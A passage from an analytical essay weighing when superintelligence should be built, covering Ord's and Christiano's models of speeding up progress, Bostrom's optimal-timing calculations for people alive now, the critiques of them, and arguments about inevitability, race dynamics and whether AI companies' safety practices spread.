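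Ord does not conclude that faster progress is bad, and his figures support a good argument for it. If the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, advancing progress is worthwhile on average if there is at least a 10% chance that the end date is fixed. In the example, the chance needs to be only 4.8%, because a century at the end is worth 21 times as much as the first. This argument works only if the future ends near its best. If value peaks early and then declines for a long time, an extra period at the end adds much less.

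An advancement might also let people skip a year of state risk, such as the risk of nuclear war, but a step risk, such as launching the first superintelligence, would just come a year earlier. Protection against natural hazards would also add little, because the natural risk of extinction is so low.

Someone who thinks the world is currently worse than nothing should welcome an advancement even if it brings the end closer, because it skips some of the bad period. They might believe, for instance, that the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs everything good in human lives, and that progress will eventually end factory farming.

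All of this concerns moving everything forward together, which nobody can do. Ord suggests that even a one-year advancement might take about as much work as everyone alive does in a year. Real projects advance some fields and leave others behind. If advancing all progress is harmful overall but advancing some parts of it is good, then advancing the rest must be even more harmful. Ord suggests that the harmful part may include scientific, technological and economic progress, and the good part may include moral and institutional progress. Similarly, a delay to AI doesn't delay everything else. Its value depends mostly on whether safeguards catch up in the meantime, and very little on the small area at the start of the curve.

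### If quality of life levels off

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a different argument against treating faster progress as a long-term priority. He expects material progress to stop long before humanity does, so our distant descendants will live after it has stopped, whatever we do now. This is hard to dispute for economic growth, since growth of only 1% a year would make output about 10⁸⁶ times today's after 20,000 years, which is more than a million times today's output for every atom in the observable universe. Christiano says that replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century much more pleasant, but in the long run the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. He thinks changing which kinds of progress come first is about ten times more important than speeding up all of them.

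Suppose the curve now rises to 10 over ten centuries and then plateaus for another 990. The total is now 9,950. If the end date is fixed, bringing everything forward by a century adds only 9.5, because people skip a century worth 0.5 and get an extra one worth 10. Making every moment 10% better adds 995, and so does removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The longer the plateau lasts, the less an advancement matters by comparison.

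Ord replied that this argument supports giving priority to existential risk, but doesn't show that faster progress is worth little or might be harmful. An advancement adds time at the plateau, and if civilization has spread to billions of billions of worlds by then, even one more year could be worth a great deal.

Ord is right if the end date is fixed. But Christiano also believes that people cause nearly all the problems that could permanently change humanity's future, and that faster progress brings those problems closer almost as quickly as it improves our ability to solve them. If he is right, reaching the plateau a century early also means leaving it a century early, so humanity gains no extra time there. Ord and Christiano therefore disagree less about plateaus than it seems, and their dispute depends more on what is likely to end humanity.

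Ord calculates that, for a species that would otherwise last a million years, a one-year advancement is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving the near future. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. Advancements could compete with reducing extinction risk if value grew exponentially until the end, since a small shift would then make every later moment better by the same percentage. Ord doubts value could grow that way, because even a civilization spreading through space in every direction would gain resources only in proportion to the cube of time.

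### Astronomical waste

Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The title refers to the energy that stars burn before a more advanced civilization can use it to support enormous numbers of happy people. Each year of delay wastes another year of that energy, which looks like an overwhelming argument for developing technology as fast as possible.

Bostrom argued that the astronomical loss from delay is an argument for safety. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically bring space settlement forward by only years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years at a constant level, one percentage point of it is ten million years. So someone who cares equally about everyone who might ever live should accept a delay of about ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Astronomical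 waste* notes that writers often use the phrase for the loss that extinction would cause, although Bostrom's subject was the loss from delay.

The calculation depends on an *impersonal* view, which counts people who may never exist as well as those who already do. People alive today will not benefit from the billionth year of civilization, and a delay of even 100 years would deprive nearly all of them of any benefit from the new technology.

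### People who are alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026), Bostrom considers the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might prevent most deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He first compares launching it immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that after a successful launch everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

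"Never" is a poor alternative to compare with, because people could wait until the technology is safer. In the timing model, present people die at a rate *m*₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r* as safety research advances. If the launch comes after *t* years, a person can expect to live for

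*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

more years. The part before the plus sign is the time lived before the launch. The rest is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), or immediately if it is already lower than that. Some of Bostrom's results are:

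| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

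The waits are short because the acceptable risks are so high. If safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when there is still a 19% chance of killing everyone. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait much longer. If the initial risk is 20% and superintelligence would remove other existential risks of 0.1% a year, Carlsmith's rough figure, their best wait is 29 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch is below 1% but not zero. Binder, who had modelled the problem from humanity's point of view in *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

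Bostrom's assumption of a constant death rate probably makes the waits too short. A rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan but implies that 2.5% of people will die next year, when the true figure is about 0.75%. Most people alive today are young enough to wait. With a rate of 0.75%, the eight-month wait becomes about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because today's population would age and die faster during the wait, but the wait would still be several years.

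The best length of wait also depends on other assumptions. In the same eight-month case, discounting future benefits by 3% a year lengthens the wait to 2.6 years, because distant centuries of life then count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it is best to launch immediately. Bostrom says that if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, but less powerful AI systems might help bring it about.

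Bostrom also argues that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a launch and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier date. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore shorten the delay. A grandparent might accept a longer wait for a grandchild's sake, but he points out that the grandchild might also want a shorter one for the grandparent's.

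### Whose interests count

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), criticizes Bostrom for considering only people alive today, and calls the resulting policy recommendations reckless. Bostrom states this limit clearly, and writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström thinks this disclaimer lets Bostrom argue for haste without having to defend it, and worries that policymakers will take the results literally. That worry has some basis, since Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave Bostrom's paper the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (2026).

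Häggström also doubts that the model captures what present people want. He expects most of them would be appalled by the offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance that everyone dies in 2030. Many care about their descendants or want humanity to continue. He would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

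In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he does not think ethics is only about the interests of existing people. He thinks those interests may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also distinguishes analysing a choice from deciding who should make it. For example, a patient can want to know the odds of an operation and still insist on making the decision.

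This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but another critic in the discussion makes a point that is harder to answer, which is that earlier generations reasoning this way would have staked everything on small chances of immortality. A generation with 40 years left would have accepted a 97% risk of extinction for a chance at 1,400 years. Even at one gamble per generation with a 50% risk, humanity would have had about a 0.1% chance of surviving ten generations. Everyone alive today benefits because their ancestors didn't take such gambles, which is a strong reason not to decide the matter by one generation's interests alone.

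The opposite extreme, that only the long-run total matters, is also hard to accept, because a tiny reduction in risk would then justify a delay that causes the deaths of hundreds of millions of people alive today. Most people would probably give weight to both concerns, and so would want a delay longer than eight months but much shorter than ten million years. That range covers nearly every policy seriously proposed for AI.

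### Objections to adding up the future

The most practical objection to Ord's framework is that nobody can predict effects over thousands of years, and most effects may fade long before then. Ord accepts that any large change, including a year's advancement, would have chaotic, unforeseeable consequences, but he thinks only a systematic change in the expected shape or length of the curve should count. Extinction is the easiest case because it could happen within our lifetimes and would end humanity's future, so people trying to prevent it have to predict only the near-term danger. The objection is much stronger against attempts to improve life in the year 10,000 by some small percentage.

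We can compare an enhancement with a cut in near-term extinction risk without knowing how long humanity will last, because both multiply the value of the whole future and so the unknown duration cancels out. The result of comparing either one with an advancement does depend on that duration.

A more basic objection is that it may not make sense to add up value over time. The framework treats five centuries at a level of 10 and a thousand centuries at a level of 0.05 as equally good, since both come to 50. Many people would choose the short, excellent future over the long, barely worthwhile one. Ord's method allows for diminishing returns from a larger population at any one time, but not from a larger number of people over all of history. Ord acknowledges that anyone who thinks what matters is the average well-being of everyone who ever lives has to reject the method.

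Economists often give less weight to later benefits just because they are later. If the value in the original ten-century example loses 1% of its weight each year, a one-century advancement raises the total from about 1 to about 2, whether or not the end comes sooner, because the lost final century has almost no weight. Discounting would therefore restore the case for faster progress, but only by treating the people at the end of history as though they hardly mattered. Ord rejects this kind of discounting. He cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to *when* others receive a benefit, even if they are impatient about their own, and argues that people matter equally whenever they live.

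Some critics of longtermism, the moral outlook that takes the very long-term future seriously, hold that present injustices deserve priority. In the plateau example, reducing the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth about 1, twice the value of everything that happens in the first century. The critics worry because, with numbers like these, almost any wrong done to people today could look acceptable if it made extinction slightly less likely.

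Ord replies that his method measures only how much value is at stake. It leaves out personal freedoms and unbreakable rules, and he does not claim that value overrides them. One can therefore accept his calculations and still refuse to sacrifice people to increase the total. This answers the charge that the method justifies atrocities, but it doesn't settle how to divide a limited budget between helping people who are poor or oppressed now and protecting people who may live later. If justice requires helping the poor, that obligation remains even when spending the money on the future would produce more total value.

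The two aims conflict less often than the arithmetic suggests. An engineered pandemic would kill the poor along with everyone else, and a permanent unjust regime would be a disaster by either standard. The aims conflict most directly over how long to delay a technology that could save lives. But most of the people who will die of poverty this year could be saved with medicines, food and clean water that already exist, so helping them does not require launching superintelligence sooner.

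## What inevitability does and does not justify

People who believe that someone will build advanced AI regardless of what they do still have to decide how to act, and they have made very different choices.

Some people want to speed up automation. Barnett and colleagues write that "the only real choice" is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. They argue separately that automating every job would be good because it would create enormous wealth and lead to medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives.

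Others take part so they can influence how AI turns out. In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that AI progress was "inexorable", but that people could still change the order in which they build things and how they use and release them. He most wanted to speed up interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, so that it would mature before models became overwhelmingly powerful.

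Pause advocates refuse to take part and press for a halt. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, as Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Pause advocates can accept that AI will come if companies keep competing as they do now. They conclude that governments should change the terms of the competition.

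### What "it will come anyway" leaves open

Knowing that a technology will exist someday is not enough to choose between these responses. The choice also depends on when the technology will arrive, what form it will take, what safeguards it will have, how much one person or company can change any of this, and whether the result would be good.

In *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, 2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely accepts that nobody can rule out human-level AI if people survive for many millennia, but he thinks it matters a great deal whether it takes 5, 20 or 100 years. He also asks why anyone who thought it inevitable would bother to persuade others. Drago makes the same complaint about Mechanize, which is recruiting engineers to bring about something it calls inevitable. He compares its founders to Marx, who considered revolution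 a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet calling for one.

The founders of Mechanize can reasonably reply that one can be certain of automation and still want it sooner. But that reply assumes the date can change. If engineers can bring automation forward by working on it, other people can delay it by refusing to work on it or by passing laws. Even if automation is bound to happen eventually, that is no reason to prefer it sooner. The case for acceleration therefore depends entirely on the benefits, and the Mechanize essay doesn't discuss the risk that people could lose control of the systems.

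Drago also objects on moral grounds. He calls the Mechanize view "technocalvinism" because it implies that nobody is to blame for speeding up a harmful technology. The name refers to the theologian John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known example of the problem in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job at a laboratory that works on them. If he refuses, a keener man will take the job and push the research along faster. Judged only by its consequences, accepting looks right. Williams thought this reasoning ignored something important, that George would be acting against his own deepest commitments.

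Even someone who cares only about consequences can't simply apply George's case to AI. George knows who would replace him and how that man would behave, whereas a researcher or an AI company has to guess.

### If one company left

According to the replacement argument, a careful company should stay at the frontier because less careful ones would take its place. If a leading company's exit would delay the frontier by three months, then its participation speeds up the field by three months, and the company has to make up for this by improving what other companies do.

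In the earlier example of a four-year gap before safeguards are ready, a 5% yearly risk added up to 18.5%. If those are the figures without the company, its participation lengthens the gap to 4.25 years and raises the total risk to 19.6%. The company offsets this increase if its influence lowers the yearly risk across the industry from 5% to about 4.7%, or if it brings the safeguards forward by three months. If its exit would delay the frontier by a year, the company would have to lower the yearly risk to about 4%.

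A company that barely affects the pace of development can justify staying with only a modest influence on others, but both effects are very hard to measure. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, told Wiblin that rivals would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would be more likely to win and could recruit more easily. He expects that progress would slow only slightly even if everybody who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies. He points out that he is not neutral, since he is married to Anthropic's president.

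Some researchers seem much harder to replace than this implies. According to Drago, Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and reportedly had to add another $500 million. A company would be unlikely to pay that much if it expected to find someone equally good.

Several companies leaving together would also have a larger effect than the sum of their individual exits. Suppose five companies can each cover most of the others' work. If one leaves, the frontier might slip by three months, but if all five leave, it would slip by much more than 15, because nobody would be left to cover for them. Each company could truthfully say that its own departure would achieve little, even though a joint departure would achieve a lot. Karnofsky replies that the others would not leave, since many of them don't believe in the risks or don't care.

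In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith accepts a version of the replacement argument. He puts the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks the benefits don't currently justify that risk, so the only viable excuse for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else might build it instead. Coordinated restraint would remove this excuse, so he concludes that a company that relies on the excuse should help bring about such restraint. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would do so.

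If a company stays in the race only because others would continue, it should welcome a reliable agreement that stops them. Its response to such an agreement is therefore a useful test of whether it means what it says. Amodei passes part of the test, since he has asked for legal limits on his own company, but some of his reasons for opposing a halt have nothing to do with competitors.

### Whether good practice spreads

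Amodei's case for taking part depends on what he calls a "Race to the Top". He explains in his November 2026 essay that this means showing that responsible practices are possible and making competitors want to match them, rather than building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail".

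He has an obvious interest in believing this, but some practices have spread. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, whose *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such policies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six organizations, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had signed international safety commitments but not yet published a framework. Competition is only part of the explanation, because companies made those commitments at a government summit in Seoul in 2024. A clearer case of competitive influence came in September 2026, when OpenAI promised to adopt embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did.

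Karnofsky expects this kind of pressure to work best for measures that cost little. He bases this on a campaign to get food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Many companies signed pledges after only small protests, and he estimates that perhaps half or more of the pledges were kept. He thinks that voluntary measures can't make the risk from AI low, and that doing so will require government policy.

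Companies find it harder to keep promises that put them at a disadvantage. Anthropic's original policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic (2026) released a new version in February and gave the replacement argument as one reason for the change: if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research group, hopes that other companies will copy the new policy's risk reports but worries that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. An influential company can therefore spread lower standards as well as higher ones. GovAI still thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make a promise it won't keep.

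Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that embedded evaluators will restrain anyone without a government behind them. Banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. If evaluators earn a fraction of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if the company's funders match those salaries, the evaluators aren't independent. He expects them to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. The objection is strong against a voluntary scheme but much weaker against the law Amodei has since proposed, especially if a public agency chose and paid the evaluators.

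Amodei admits that this influence has a drawback. He says the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The industry's history supports this. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return, and Drago traces today's investment boom to its decision to release ChatGPT. Showing that a model is worth building also removes competitors' doubt. Lovely notes that the computing power to train GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, had existed for more than a decade, but people didn't know whether it was worth doing.

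Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, presenting it as more safety-minded than OpenAI. The two companies are now fierce rivals, and Coxon thinks they care more about beating each other than about safety. This is fairly good evidence that well-meaning entrants intensify competition, though nobody can say how fast AI would have advanced without them.

A leading company also needs to be far enough ahead to give up some of its lead for safety. The online discussion *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* questions whether Anthropic's strategy makes sense without a substantial lead, and considers such a lead unlikely while so many others are racing.

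### How expecting a race can cause one

Believing that a technology is inevitable can help make it so, because a government that prepares to race gives its rival a reason to do the same. In the earlier game with a 30% risk of catastrophe, a country should hold back only if it puts the chance of its rival racing below about 29%. With the same technology and payoffs, both countries race if they put that chance at 35%, and both hold back if they put it at 25%.

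Something like this seems to be happening among AI researchers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July petition by AI company employees, describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said there was sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, developers are racing partly because they overestimate the threat from their rivals.

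Anthropic's new policy shows how an expectation can change behaviour before the expected situation arises. The company acknowledges that careful developers have not yet paused while reckless ones carried on, but it considers this likely enough to prepare for. That may be sensible, but it also gives competitors reason not to count on Anthropic to hold back alone.

Lovely's historical example is the atomic bomb, which the United States built in the mistaken belief that Germany was ahead. He quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who is unsure when "or possibly even if" anyone would have built one otherwise. Someone probably would have eventually, since physicists in several countries knew about fission by 1939 and the work would have become cheaper, but a delay of many years is quite plausible. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany had no bomb, but the project continued,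 and Rotblat was the only scientist to leave it on those grounds. Correcting a false belief about a rival may therefore do little to stop a project once it has its own staff, budget and purpose.

Determinists such as Barnett and colleagues can answer that the incentives exist whatever anyone believes, since companies want the profits whether or not they think the technology is inevitable. This answer is right wherever racing is the better choice regardless of what the rival does, as in the game when the risk of catastrophe is below 20%. Karnofsky said in July 2025 that AI is largely in this situation, because too many of those involved don't want to slow down. The heads of several rival companies have since said that AI development should slow. That is easy to say, but it is some evidence that more of them would accept a shared limit than he assumed.

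The incentives also depend partly on what people decide. Karpf argues that technology develops in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation helps determine which direction that is. Lovely adds that governments care about employment and social stability as well as growth, and could write rules that affect only companies able to spend more than $100 million on a single training run. If voters and officials believe nothing can work, they won't try such rules, and the incentives will stay as they are.

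Lovely cites Beyond Coal as evidence that campaigners can overcome strong incentives. The campaign helped close more than a third of American coal plants in its first five years. Cheap natural gas was also a major reason they closed, so the case also supports the determinists' point that people give up a technology more easily when they have a substitute.
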